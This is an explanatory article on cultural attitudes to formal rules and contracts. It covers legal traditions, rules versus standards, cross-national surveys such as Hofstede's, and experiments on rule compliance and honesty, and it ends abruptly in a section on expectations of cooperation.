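# Cultural attitudes to formal rules and contracts, and the transfer of governance models between countries

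## What does it mean for a country to be attached to rules?

Countries differ in how much law they write, how long their contracts are, how literally judges and officials read a text, and how far people obey it. Comparative lawyers, economists and cross-cultural psychologists have tried to measure and explain these differences. Possible explanations include legal culture (the habits and expectations that a country's lawyers, officials and citizens have about making, reading and using law), courts and constitutions, and how far people trust one another. The causes matter in practice because governments often borrow laws from abroad, and a law that works well in the country that wrote it can do little, or do harm, in another. In 2024, for example, the European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act, a long binding statute on artificial intelligence (AI), and other governments have had to decide whether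 to copy it.

The evidence is against ranking countries on a single scale from relaxed to rule-bound. Britain, for example, writes very long laws but runs informal courts.

### Common law and civil law

Legal scholars group national legal systems into a few families, or legal traditions, whose members share origins and methods. In common law, which began in England, appellate judges make much of the law by deciding particular disputes, and later courts follow those decisions as precedents. Two opposing sides argue the case before a judge. Civil law goes back to Roman law, which scholars rediscovered in medieval Italy. Civil-law countries put their law into statutes and comprehensive codes, rely heavily on legal scholars to interpret the codes, and tend to let the judge lead the inquiry.

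La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, sorted 150 countries by the origin of their commercial law. They counted 42 common-law countries and 108 civil-law countries, of which 84 belong to the French branch, 19 to the German and 5 to the Scandinavian. The French branch is modelled on Napoleon's codes of the early nineteenth century. The German branch, whose commercial code dates from 1897, has similar procedures but gives judges more room to make law. Scandinavian law draws less on Roman law than either, and most writers treat it as a separate branch.

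Legal traditions spread mostly through conquest and colonisation. Britain took common law to what became the United States, Canada, Australia and India. Napoleon's armies carried his codes into Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and parts of Germany, and France later extended its law to much of Africa, the Near East and Indochina. Other governments adopted foreign law voluntarily. Japan adopted German law, and Russia and Turkey borrowed from France in the nineteenth century because they wanted to modernise. The new states of Latin America also turned to French law after independence, partly because their military leaders admired Napoleon. The Soviet Union spread a socialist tradition, which most of its former territories and satellites dropped after the Berlin Wall fell. A law or legal institution that one country copies from another is called a legal transplant, and on this account most of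 the world's legal systems began as transplants.

How a country came by its law matters a good deal to researchers. Suppose Japan prospered after it adopted German codes. The codes may have helped, or the ambition that led Japan to adopt them may have produced the growth anyway. Conquered countries had no such choice, so La Porta and colleagues treat colonial law as something close to an experiment. But colonisers also brought officials, training and ways of thinking about law, as they stress, so it is hard to separate the effect of the codes from the effects of the rest.

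*Courts* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2003) sets out two rival accounts of why the traditions diverged. One starts with the French Revolution. The revolutionaries and Napoleon distrusted judges and wrote codes of procedure to control them, whereas English and American judges had been on the winning side of their own revolutions and kept their independence. The other goes back to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. France was then more violent than England, so powerful men could more easily threaten or bribe whoever decided a case, and strict procedure offered some protection. England was peaceful enough to let juries of neighbours settle disputes. In both accounts, formal procedure was a response to worries about the people who apply the law.

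Legislatures in common-law countries pass many statutes, and civil-law judges routinely interpret their codes, so the contrast between the two systems is easy to exaggerate. La Porta and colleagues still argue that the systems differ in style, with common law supporting the outcomes of private markets and civil law replacing them with outcomes the state prefers. They call this the strong form of their theory.

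### Rules and standards

Lawmakers in either tradition have to choose between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 km/h, fixes in advance what people may do. A standard, such as "drive safely", leaves the judgement until after somebody has driven. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in terms of who has to gather information and when. Rules take more effort to write, because officials have to work out the answer beforehand. Standards take more effort to use, because each person has to guess what a judge would say, and the judge then has to work it out from scratch.

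A small example shows what follows; all its numbers are invented. A ministry wants to keep chemicals out of rivers. Listing the banned substances and the approved ways of disposing of them takes €1,000,000 of studies and drafting. A law that merely requires "safe disposal" costs €100,000 to write. Under the list, each business spends €100 on finding out what to do. Under the vaguer law it spends €1,000 on tests and legal advice. (Court costs would widen the gap, so leave them out.) If $F$ is the cost of writing the law and $c$ the cost each time somebody applies it, the two come out equal when the number of applications is

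$$n^* = \frac{F_{rule} - F_{standard}}{c_{standard} - c_{rule}} = \frac{900{,}000}{900} = 1{,}000.$$

For 5,000 dry cleaners, the rule costs €1.5 million in total and the standard costs €5.1 million. For 50 laboratories that use a rare solvent, the rule costs €1,005,000 and the standard costs €150,000. Rules therefore cost less than standards when the same situation keeps recurring, but more when each situation is unusual.

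The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often people face a decision, which is the number that matters. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that a clear rule may produce almost no litigation because countless people follow it easily. Clear rules also improve behaviour, because people who can easily learn what is allowed are less likely to give up something harmless or do something harmful. There are exceptions, such as tax evaders, who find a precise rule easier to get round than a vague one.

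A precedent partly turns a standard into a rule, so common-law countries also build up rules, but later and through their courts. Kaplow is sceptical of this delay. Waiting can be worthwhile if judges learn something in the meantime, but many precedents rest on hardly more information than was available at the start.

The choice between rules and standards does not settle how detailed a law should be, though people often confuse the two questions. A single speed limit for every road in the country is a rule with almost no detail, while a tax code is a rule-like system with an enormous amount. A law's wording can also mislead. If everyone knows that judges will follow a certain government study of dangerous chemicals, a vague ban on "hazardous" discharges works much as a list of those chemicals would. Comparing the length of countries' statutes therefore measures how detailed their laws are,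 not whether the countries prefer rules to standards.

### Four kinds of attachment

A country might be attached to rules in that its lawmakers write many detailed ones, its people approve of having them, its people obey them, or its judges and officials read them literally.

The best comparison of how much countries write into their laws comes from EU directives, which each member state has to turn into national law, so that many legislatures write to nearly the same brief. Cooter and Ginsburg (2002), in *Leximetrics*, a preliminary draft, counted the words in the national versions and adjusted for the wordiness of each language. One directive told large multinationals to set up works councils, bodies through which managers consult employees. The British law ran to 20,676 words, Luxembourg's to 11,916, Germany's to 6,133 and Norway's to 509. Countries that wrote at length on works councils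 also tended to do so on product liability (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match) and on immigration (0.74). The pattern was much weaker for online commerce, where the data were incomplete. The sample covers only fifteen European countries, and length is a crude measure because, as Cooter and Ginsburg admit, a speed limit is both short and exact.

Legal tradition explains at most part of this. Ireland, the other common-law country in the group, wrote 8,260 words, fewer than Luxembourg or Spain. The British figure also fits poorly with La Porta and colleagues' description of common-law statutes as often highly imprecise, with the courts expected to fill them in. Kaplow's argument about frequency fits no better. A large country can spread the cost of drafting over more people, yet small Luxembourg wrote nearly twice as much as Germany. *Fragmented Political Structures and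 Fragmented Law* gives a more political explanation, attributing complex legislation to divided institutions, unstable coalitions and lawmakers who distrust the bodies that will enforce their laws.

Red tape means rules that stay in force and take effort to obey but do not serve their purpose. A one-page form that nobody reads is therefore red tape, while a long law, such as a detailed safety code, may be useful.

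Private parties also write rules for themselves. A formal contract is a written agreement that sets out duties and remedies a court could enforce. Where the contract doesn't cover a point, the law often supplies a default rule, such as where the seller must deliver the goods. In Cooter and Ginsburg's data, countries with longer works-council statutes also had longer private agreements, although firms might be expected to write less where the law covers more. Other businesses rely on relational contracting, keeping their agreements because they trust each other, expect to deal again and care about their reputations, regardless of the written terms. American lawyers tend to write long contracts. In one planned exchange of shares between an American and a European company, the American lawyers' drafts came to about 10,000 words, and the European side replaced them with a 1,400-word version that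 served the same purpose.

GLOBE, a survey of 62 societies, asked people how far their society has rules or laws to cover situations, and how far it should. It combined the answers with others on order and predictability. The more orderly and rule-governed people said their society was, the less of this they tended to want, with a correlation of −0.62. Maseland and van Hoorn (2009), in *Explaining the Negative Correlation between Values and Practices*, compare rules with bread, which people want more of when they are short of it. If they are right, strong support for rules in a survey may be a sign that rules are scarce. Their explanation fits seven of the nine things GLOBE measured. It fails for gender equality, where practice and preference rose together, so it is unlikely to be a complete explanation.

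People do not necessarily obey a rule because it is written down or because they approve of it. They break rules they would vote for and follow rules they resent. Widespread disobedience also does not always mean that a rule has failed. Kaplow gives the example of a complicated scheme for the routes that hazardous cargo may take. Most drivers will never learn it because they rarely carry anything dangerous, but the hauliers who do so every week will, and their obedience is what matters. A survey of the general public would find that most people did not know the scheme, which would wrongly suggest that it was useless.

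Reading rules literally is the sense closest to what lawyers call formalism, which means relying on written text and fixed procedure rather than on purpose, discretion or informal settlement. An official who reads a speed limit literally would fine a speeding ambulance driver, while one who considers its purpose would let the driver go. The eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu gave the best-known statement of the literal ideal when he described judges as "no more than the mouth that pronounces the words of the law". A serious argument for it is that fixed procedures make it harder for a rich or well-connected party to pressure the judge.

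No index measures literal reading across the world directly. The nearest well-known one is that of Djankov and colleagues, who asked law firms in 109 countries how a landlord would evict a tenant for not paying rent, and scored how far the procedure departs from a chat in front of a sensible neighbour. Zero is the neighbour and seven the most formal court. Common-law countries average 3.02 and French civil-law countries 4.38. The United States, for all its long contracts, scores 2.97, well below France at 3.60. Putting these scores beside Cooter and Ginsburg's word counts gives every combination:

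| Country | Words in works-council law | Court formalism in an eviction (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20,676 | 2.22 |
| Spain | 10,351 | 4.81 |
| Finland | 1,204 | 2.53 |
| Norway | 509 | 3.71 |

The index mostly measures how closely the law prescribes the steps of a lawsuit, and a judge could follow every step and still read a statute generously. One part comes closer to measuring attachment to the text of the law, because it records whether the complaint and the judgment must cite the law and whether the judge may decide on general fairness instead. The United States and the United Kingdom are both common-law countries, but on this part the United States gets the maximum score, as do France and Germany, while the United Kingdom gets a third of that.

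Long statutes and informal courts may even tend to occur together. Cooter and Ginsburg argue that drafters go into detail when they want to control whoever will interpret the text. A party that expects to stay in power and has the judges on its side can write short statutes, while one that faces independent judges will try to constrain them with detail. That would fit Britain, where judges have wide discretion and Parliament writes at length, but not Spain, where the statute is long and the courts are formal.

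## Do surveys show that some national cultures prefer rules?

Since the 1970s psychologists and management researchers have given the same questionnaire to people in dozens of countries. They have found real differences between national averages, but these have more to do with nervousness at work, loyalty to friends and unwritten manners than with law, and the best-known measure has replicated poorly. The surveys tested the idea that people in some countries simply like rules, which is a more popular explanation for long laws than Cooter and Ginsburg's. Cooter and Ginsburg argue that divided governments and suspicion of judges can produce long laws, in which case a country may end up with many rules that its people never wanted.

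### Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance

In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede ranked countries on four dimensions, using staff surveys that IBM ran in its offices around the world between about 1967 and 1973. One dimension was uncertainty avoidance, meaning how uncomfortable people feel in uncertain or ambiguous situations.

Three questions went into the score. Staff reported how often they felt nervous or tense at work and how long they expected to stay with IBM. They also reported whether they agreed that an employee should not break company rules, even in the company's interest. Hofstede combined the answers like this:

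$$\text{UAI} = 300 - 30R - E - 40S$$

$R$ is the country's average answer about rules, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). $E$ is the percentage of staff who expected to leave within five years. $S$ is the average answer about stress, from 1 (always nervous) to 5 (never). A country therefore scores high if its staff are nervous, expect to stay and respect company rules. Greece scored highest, at 112, and Singapore lowest, at 8. Portugal and Japan were also near the top, and Denmark and Sweden near the bottom.

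The stress question has a larger multiplier than the rules question, so two countries can hold identical views on rules and still get very different scores. If their staff differ only in their average stress answer, with 2.8 in one country and 3.3 in the other, the scores differ by 20 points. That is more than the gap between the United States (46) and Sweden (29).

Hofstede grouped these questions because their national averages tended to move together, not to measure how much people like rules. According to the Geert Hofstede exhibition, a website about his work, the dimension concerns stress, ambiguity and the rituals people use to cope with them, though people sometimes misread it as a liking for rules. Those rituals may include "an abundance of rules that are not necessarily kept".

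The misreading is easy to find, though. On its country pages, The Culture Factor, a consultancy that uses Hofstede's model, treats Sweden's uncertainty avoidance score of 29 as a sign of a relaxed society whose people want no more rules than necessary. Only one of the three original questions was about rules, and it asked about IBM's rules, not Sweden's. The GLOBE survey added to the confusion by using the same name for its own questions about rules and order, none of which mentions nervousness.

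### Lying for a friend

Fons Trompenaars, a Dutch management consultant, came closer to asking about law. His *Riding the Waves of Culture* (1997) distinguishes universalists, who feel bound by standards that apply to everybody, from particularists, who give more weight to what they owe particular people. His best-known test is a dilemma devised by the American researchers Stouffer and Toby. You are in a car with a close friend, who hits a pedestrian while driving at 35 miles per hour where the limit is 20. Nobody else saw it. The friend's lawyer tells you that if you swear the speed was 20, your friend may escape serious consequences. Does your friend have a right to expect this, and would you do it?

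Trompenaars counted people as universalist if they thought the friend had no right to the lie, or had some right but would not get it. In Switzerland 97 per cent gave such an answer, and in Venezuela 32 per cent. He then put two similar dilemmas to his respondents. In one, a restaurant critic has to review a friend's bad restaurant. In the other, a doctor working for an insurance company has small doubts about a friend's health. The countries did not keep their places:

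| Country | Would not lie about the accident (%) | Would not soften the review (%) | Would not hide the medical doubts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Romania | 88 | 68 | 44 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 54 | 65 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |

Americans and Chinese differ by 46 points on the accident case but do not differ on the insurance case. Trompenaars suggests that Japanese and Indonesian respondents saw the insurance case as a question of loyalty to a company, which outweighed loyalty to one outsider. If he is right, the answers depend on which group has a claim on the person as well as on respect for rules in general.

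Answers to the accident question also depend on what people think of the courts. Someone who expects a fair trial has less reason to lie for a friend than someone who expects the police to demand a bribe. Trompenaars asks what happens when a corrupt elite uses the law as a weapon. A low score may reflect bad institutions as much as a culture that puts friends first.

Trompenaars also claims that heavy contracts are normal in universalist countries, while particularists treat a contract as a rough guideline. His evidence is a set of business stories. In one, an Arab manufacturer stopped ordering ball-bearings about six years into a ten-year contract because the Canadian who had signed it had left his company. None of the dilemmas involves a contract, and someone who refuses to commit perjury may still dislike paperwork. The scores also fit badly with how much countries legislate. On the accident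 dilemma, 91 per cent of British respondents and 87 per cent of Germans gave universalist answers, yet Germany's works-council law is less than a third as long as Britain's.

Trompenaars's data came from about 30,000 managers in 55 countries, all of them at international companies. Hofstede criticized the scales. Peter Woolliams, who wrote the statistical appendix to Trompenaars's book, replied that Hofstede had looked at single questions or simple averages instead of the weighted combinations Trompenaars uses. But Woolliams also explains that Trompenaars kept revising those combinations to separate countries as much as possible, so large national differences on these scales are partly a result of their design.

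### Tight and loose cultures

Other researchers have studied social norms rather than written rules. Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. A tight culture has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while a loose one has weak norms and more tolerance. Respondents rated six statements about their country as a whole, such as that it has very clear expectations for how people should act in most situations, or that others will strongly disapprove of inappropriate behaviour. The instructions defined norms as standards that are "generally unwritten".

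Pakistan (12.3), Malaysia (11.8) and India (11.0) had the highest tightness scores, and Estonia (2.6) and Ukraine (1.6) had the lowest. Respondents also judged 12 behaviours in 15 settings, such as cursing in a library or eating in a bank. People in tighter countries tended to accept a narrower range of behaviour (the correlation between the two measures was 0.55).

Gelfand argues that societies under threat need more coordination and so develop stricter norms. Tight nations had denser populations in 1500 (a correlation of 0.77, after allowing for national income) and more floods, droughts and disease. They were also more likely to have autocratic governments and to keep the death penalty. Causation probably runs both ways, as she acknowledges, since an autocratic government can tighten norms as well as result from them. With only 33 nations and dozens of correlations, a few of the links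 may also be due to chance.

Unwritten norms overlap with formal rules to some extent. Managers in tight countries relied more on formal procedures and on their superiors, but the correlation was 0.40, which leaves about five-sixths of the variation unexplained. Tight countries also do not necessarily write long laws. Norway has the highest tightness score of any western European country in the sample (9.5), yet its works-council law was very short.

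### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A single score for a whole country assumes that a strict society is strict about most things. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) tests this with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 kinds of behaviour in 10 situations between July 2023 and May 2024. It reports that societies largely agree on which acts are worse than others. According to the researchers' plain-language account, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, ratings of different acts within one society varied much more than ratings of the same act across societies.

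The remaining differences, even in manners, do not fit on one scale from strict to relaxed. The researchers asked why somebody might object to each act, and the main reasons were that it was vulgar, was inconsiderate or made no sense. They also gave people moral choices, such as whether to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's family. Societies that put individuals first, with Sweden at the top, were more permissive overall, particularly about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that bothers other people. Countries with stricter norms about talking in the cinema, for instance, tended to have looser ones about laughing in the park.

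Twelve of the behaviours had also appeared in Gelfand's survey, so the answers could be compared over twenty years. People still disapproved of the same acts in the same places. The changes were small, but crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies with comparable figures, and arguing became less acceptable in most of them.

The respondents were 27 on average, and more than half were students, so national norms may differ more among older people. Many respondents also failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but the main results held among the 15,599 who passed.

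### What the scores have in common

Hofstede's index mostly measures stress, with one question on approval of company rules. Trompenaars's accident dilemma tests whether people think a legal duty outweighs a friendship, and Gelfand's scale measures the strength of unwritten norms. If all three reflected a single preference for rules, the same countries would rank near the top each time.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | Would not lie about the accident (%) | Tightness |
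|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 112 | 61 | 3.9 |
| Japan | 92 | 68 | 8.6 |
| France | 86 | 73 | 6.3 |
| United States | 46 | 93 | 5.1 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 91 | 6.9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 69 | 10.4 |

Gelfand found no significant link between tightness and uncertainty avoidance across the countries in her study, whether she used Hofstede's scores or GLOBE's. Greece, for example, is loose despite having the highest uncertainty avoidance on Hofstede's scale, and Singapore is tight despite having the lowest. She suggests the relationship might even be negative, because people who know exactly what others expect of them have less to be nervous about.

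None of these scores measures whether people like statutes or contracts. Britain's low uncertainty avoidance would suggest that its laws are short, but they are not. Researchers have to ask about attitudes to contracts directly and observe whether people obey rules.

### Objections to national scores

Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, published the best-known critique of Hofstede in 2002, under the subtitle "A triumph of faith; a failure of analysis". He objected to generalizing from IBM staff to whole nations. A difference between Greek and British IBM staff can be attributed to nationality only if IBM has the same company culture everywhere and each occupation has the same culture everywhere, and McSweeney saw no good reason to assume either. He also pointed out that some countries' scores are based on very few people, such as Singapore's, which came from 58.

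Hofstede replied that he was measuring differences between countries and did not need typical citizens. People with the same employer and similar jobs suit that purpose well, because their pay, education and working conditions vary less. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker if IBM recruited different sorts of people in different countries. A job at IBM in 1970 was probably much more unusual in Pakistan than in the United States.

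Researchers also dispute whether the questionnaires are reliable. If several questions measure one thing, countries that score high on one question should score high on the others. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, for which 0.70 is the usual minimum. Spector and two colleagues tried the 1994 version of Hofstede's questionnaire in 23 countries and found mostly poor values. Hofstede blamed badly matched samples and argued that his scores were already well established. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, then tested the 2013 version on 22,863 people in 57 countries. Alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance (acceptance of unequal power). To address the objection about matching, they repeated the analysis with only female students aged 18 to 28, and no value exceeded 0.37. They did not test uncertainty avoidance.

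The IBM surveys are also more than fifty years old, so their results may be out of date. Hofstede maintained that national values have centuries-old roots and change slowly. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis (a pooled study of earlier research) in which later surveys matched his country scores fairly closely, but less so over time. Either the cultures or the questionnaires have changed, and the pooled results cannot show which.

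Even an accurate national average is a poor guide to a person. In Gelfand's survey, country accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in answers about tightness, and the rest was variation among people in the same country. The averages are nevertheless precise, because each comes from about 207 people. If $\rho$ is the share of variation due to country and $k$ the number of respondents per country, the reliability of the average is

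$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{207 \times 0.13}{1 + 206 \times 0.13} \approx 0.97.$$

Suppose one country is a standard deviation tighter than the average country and another is a standard deviation looser. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the tighter country will report stricter norms than a random person from the looser one about 71 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two countries did not differ. Hofstede held that his dimensions describe societies, not individuals, but people who use the scores to prepare for a meeting with one foreign colleague often forget this.

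Attempts to replicate uncertainty avoidance have had mixed results. *Culture and Organizations*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replication studies, lists a success from 2014, in which Minkov and Hofstede used national samples from 25 European countries and Israel and got scores that correlated 0.81 with the originals. A larger test, Minkov and Kaasa's *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2020), failed to replicate the dimension. It used national samples from 47 countries, with more than 50,000 respondents, and asked questions about work and stress similar to Hofstede's. The answers did not form a consistent scale and had no association with his index. Minkov, who had worked with Hofstede on the European study, now regards uncertainty avoidance as an artifact of the IBM data. The European result may reflect a contrast within Europe that is not found worldwide.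 A revised version of Hofstede's individualism replicated almost perfectly in the same 47 countries, so the survey could detect national differences.

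## Do people in some countries obey rules more, or read them more literally?

People often break rules that they approve of, so surveys of values are a poor guide to obedience. Economists and psychologists have instead measured obedience in experiments where people earn more by breaking a rule. In the simplest of these, a little over half of participants obey, with small differences between the few countries tested. National differences are wider when people can lie without anyone finding out, and they were very large among diplomats who could park illegally in New York without paying fines. But the diplomats' unpaid tickets almost disappeared once the city began punishing offenders, so in that case enforcement mattered more than nationality.

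Researchers know less about how literally people read rules. People tend to go by a rule's wording rather than its purpose, and this tendency is stronger in some countries than in others. However, Polish and Brazilian legal professionals decided test cases in much the same way, although their countries' courts have opposite reputations for literal reading.

### Obeying a pointless rule

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments that removed almost every ordinary reason to obey. In the main experiment, a person alone at a computer moves a circle across the screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. Participants start with 20 units of money, worth one US dollar in total, and lose one unit every second. They read that the fastest movers earn the most, but also that "the rule is to wait" until the light turns green, which takes 12 seconds.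 Nobody enforces the rule, and jumping the light harms no one.

The four sets of experiments had 14,034 English-speaking participants, most of them Americans who do small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the basic version, 70 per cent waited for the green light. When participants first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn, 58 per cent waited. Those who obeyed gave up about 48 per cent of what they could have made. To test whether people were acting out of habit, the researchers then replaced the traffic light with a grey waiting area and a cross, and 60 per cent still waited.

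Some of this obedience depends on what people expect of others. People who had not done the task guessed that about 60 per cent would obey, and nine in ten thought that people would regard jumping the light as inappropriate. The researchers also asked participants what they would do at different levels of obedience by others, from hardly anyone to nearly everyone. About 23 per cent obeyed whatever the others did, about 30 per cent obeyed only once enough others did, and roughly a third never obeyed. So, at least in this task, far fewer people respect rules for their own sake than obey them.

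Punishment had an effect only when it was likely. In a further experiment 55 per cent obeyed the plain rule, and 61 per cent did when breaking it cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. The researchers then added a chance $p$ that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings. Suppose someone who cares only about money keeps $B$ by jumping the light and $W$ by waiting. Breaking the rule pays when

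$$(1-p)B > W.$$

People who waited kept about 52 per cent of what they could have earned, so breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the risk $p$ is below about 0.48. A 10 per cent risk should therefore make no difference to someone who cares only about earnings, and obedience did stay almost the same, at 62 per cent. A 90 per cent risk should make everyone wait, but only 78 per cent did. Some people may have gambled on getting away with it, and others may have expected everyone else to break the rule.

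These figures are a baseline from Americans on one website and some British students, and do not compare countries. Other researchers have since run the same task or similar ones elsewhere. In a Berlin laboratory, 53 per cent of participants aged 10 to 20 obeyed, as did 55 per cent of a Swedish online sample. A different task told participants to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. Participants from five countries obeyed at similar rates, averaging 56 per cent. A large national difference in basic respect for rules ought to show up in tasks like these, and so far it has not. The evidence is still thin, because the studies cover few countries and participants can lose no more than about a dollar.

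People might also obey less when they dislike whoever makes the rules, which would matter in countries where citizens distrust their government. Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, tested this on 8,340 Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election. Participants watched a pile of 20 coins shrink by one coin a second. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus before stopping the loss. The share who obeyed was 57.8 per cent when the experimenter set the rule, 52.6 per cent when a supporter of the participant's own party set it, and 52.3 per cent when a supporter of the opposing party did.

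Personal distance mattered a little more than party. Of the participants who felt close to the person setting the rule, 55.7 per cent obeyed, compared with 50.3 per cent of those who felt distant. But the rule, which was to wait for a plus sign, had no political content, so someone who obeys it when an opponent sets it may still refuse to follow that opponent's tax law.

### Honesty when nobody can check

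Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, compared many more countries. They asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die twice under a cup and report the first roll. Students earned one unit of money for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six. Only the student could see the die, so the researchers could not identify individual lies, but they could detect lying in a group because honest students would claim 2.5 units on average.

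A student who wants more money but does not want to feel like a liar may report the better of the two rolls. There are 36 equally likely pairs of rolls. Only one of them, a double six, earns nothing, while 11 contain a five. If everybody bent the rule in this way, the average claim would be

$$\frac{(0\times1)+(1\times3)+(2\times5)+(3\times7)+(4\times9)+(5\times11)}{36} = \frac{125}{36} \approx 3.47.$$

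The researchers compared the claims with an index of how common rule-breaking is in each country, which combines corruption, the size of the untaxed economy and the fairness of politics. The two groups of students fell on either side of the 3.47 mark:

| Group | Average claim |
|---|---|
| If everyone reported honestly | 2.50 |
| Students in 14 countries with less rule-breaking than the world average | 3.17 |
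| If everyone reported the better roll | 3.47 |
| Students in 9 countries with more rule-breaking than the world average | 3.53 |
| If everyone claimed the maximum | 5.00 |

Students in every country claimed more than honest reporting would produce, but no group came close to claiming the maximum. The gap between the two sets of countries is reliable but modest, at 0.36 units, which is less than a quarter of the typical spread among individuals.

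Students in the countries with more rule-breaking were more likely to bend the rule, but no more likely to lie outright. A six earned nothing, so hardly anyone would lie to report one, and multiplying the share of students who reported a six by six gives a rough estimate of how many were fully honest. This estimated share averaged 49 per cent, ranged from 4 to 87 per cent, and was lower where rule-breaking was common. The estimated share who would claim a five whatever they rolled averaged 16 per cent and was unrelated to the index. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers' formula would count a sixth of students as outright liars even if every student merely reported the better roll.

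Gächter and Schulz suggest that people judge how much dishonesty they can excuse in themselves by what they see around them. The students could not have caused the corruption in the index, because most of them were children in 2003, when its data were collected, at least eight years before the experiment. But their parents' generation may have both run corrupt institutions and taught its children to tolerate small lies. The link held when the researchers replaced the index with limits on government power in the 1890s, so the causes may go back a long way.

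Students are useful for comparing countries because they are about the same age and lead similar lives in most of them. But student samples cannot show how honest a whole country is. University students are a small elite in some countries and close to half of their age group in others, so part of the difference between two samples may be a difference in social class.

### Parking in New York

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets without penalty. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million in fines. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries. The records cover the real behavior of officials who parked in the same few streets and were equally free from punishment.

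In October 2002 the State Department gave the city permission to take the diplomatic plates off cars with several unpaid tickets, and that month the city took plates from 30 countries' cars as a warning to others. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent.

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
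| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Pakistan | 70.3 | 1.21 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 12.9 | 0.52 |

Diplomats from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had no unpaid parking tickets even when they could have ignored them. This is hard to explain if people break any unenforced rule that gets in their way. Habits from home clearly had some influence. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets, even after accounting for region, national income and government pay.

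The raw correlation was much weaker, though, with a magnitude of 0.18, so corruption rankings alone explain only about 3 per cent of the variation. Kuwait had the worst record by far but did not rank as especially corrupt. Pakistan had the strictest social norms of the 33 nations in Gelfand's survey, but its diplomats still parked illegally in Manhattan. Some of the figures also depend on very few people. Chad, which had the third-worst record, had two diplomats in New York. Diplomats from Turkey, Malaysia and two other countries got plenty of tickets but paid them, so these data understate how often they parked illegally.

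Diplomats also collected more parking tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large among those from countries with little corruption. Perhaps they noticed that colleagues who parked illegally were not punished.

Fisman and Miguel judged that enforcement had a larger effect than any of these national differences. Kuwaiti diplomats had more unpaid tickets per head than Italians before enforcement, and fewer afterwards. The records cover only unpaid tickets, so part of the fall may come from diplomats who still parked illegally but started to pay. Diplomats also had a lot to lose, because a car without its plates is useless. A government that can seldom catch rule-breakers should not expect the same 98 per cent fall.

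### Expecting others to cooperate

Both the traffic-light experiments and the behaviour of long-serving diplomats suggest that people copy those around them. If so, two countries could differ in obedience because their people expect different things of one another, even if they care equally about rules. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, separated the two explanations in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

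Their experiment involved cooperation without any stated rule. Four people each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it in. If player $i$ contributes $g_i$, that player ends up with

$$20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4).$$

Each player gets 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything gets 44, so everyone is tempted to let the others contribute. People face the same temptation with taxes and many environmental rules.

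Weber and colleagues asked each student how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, and how much they expected the others to give. In all four countries the most common type of student gave more when others gave more, and the share of such students was about the same. British and American students responded somewhat more strongly, adding 0.44 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.29 in Morocco and Turkey. Expectations differed more than these responses did, and British and American students gave more because they expected others to give more.

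International trust surveys are consistent with this. About 5 per cent of people in Britain and 6 per cent in the United States say that most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 13 per cent in Turkey and 20 per cent in Morocco.

If the same holds for rules, a government might improve obedience by showing people that most others already obey. But expectations alone may not keep two countries apart for long. In Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo's baseline experiments, about 36 per cent of people said they would wait at the light if hardly anyone else did, and about 60 per cent if nearly everyone did. A straight line through those two figures gives the share who obey, $C$, when people expect a share $b$ to obey:

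$$C = 0.33 + 0.30\,b.$$

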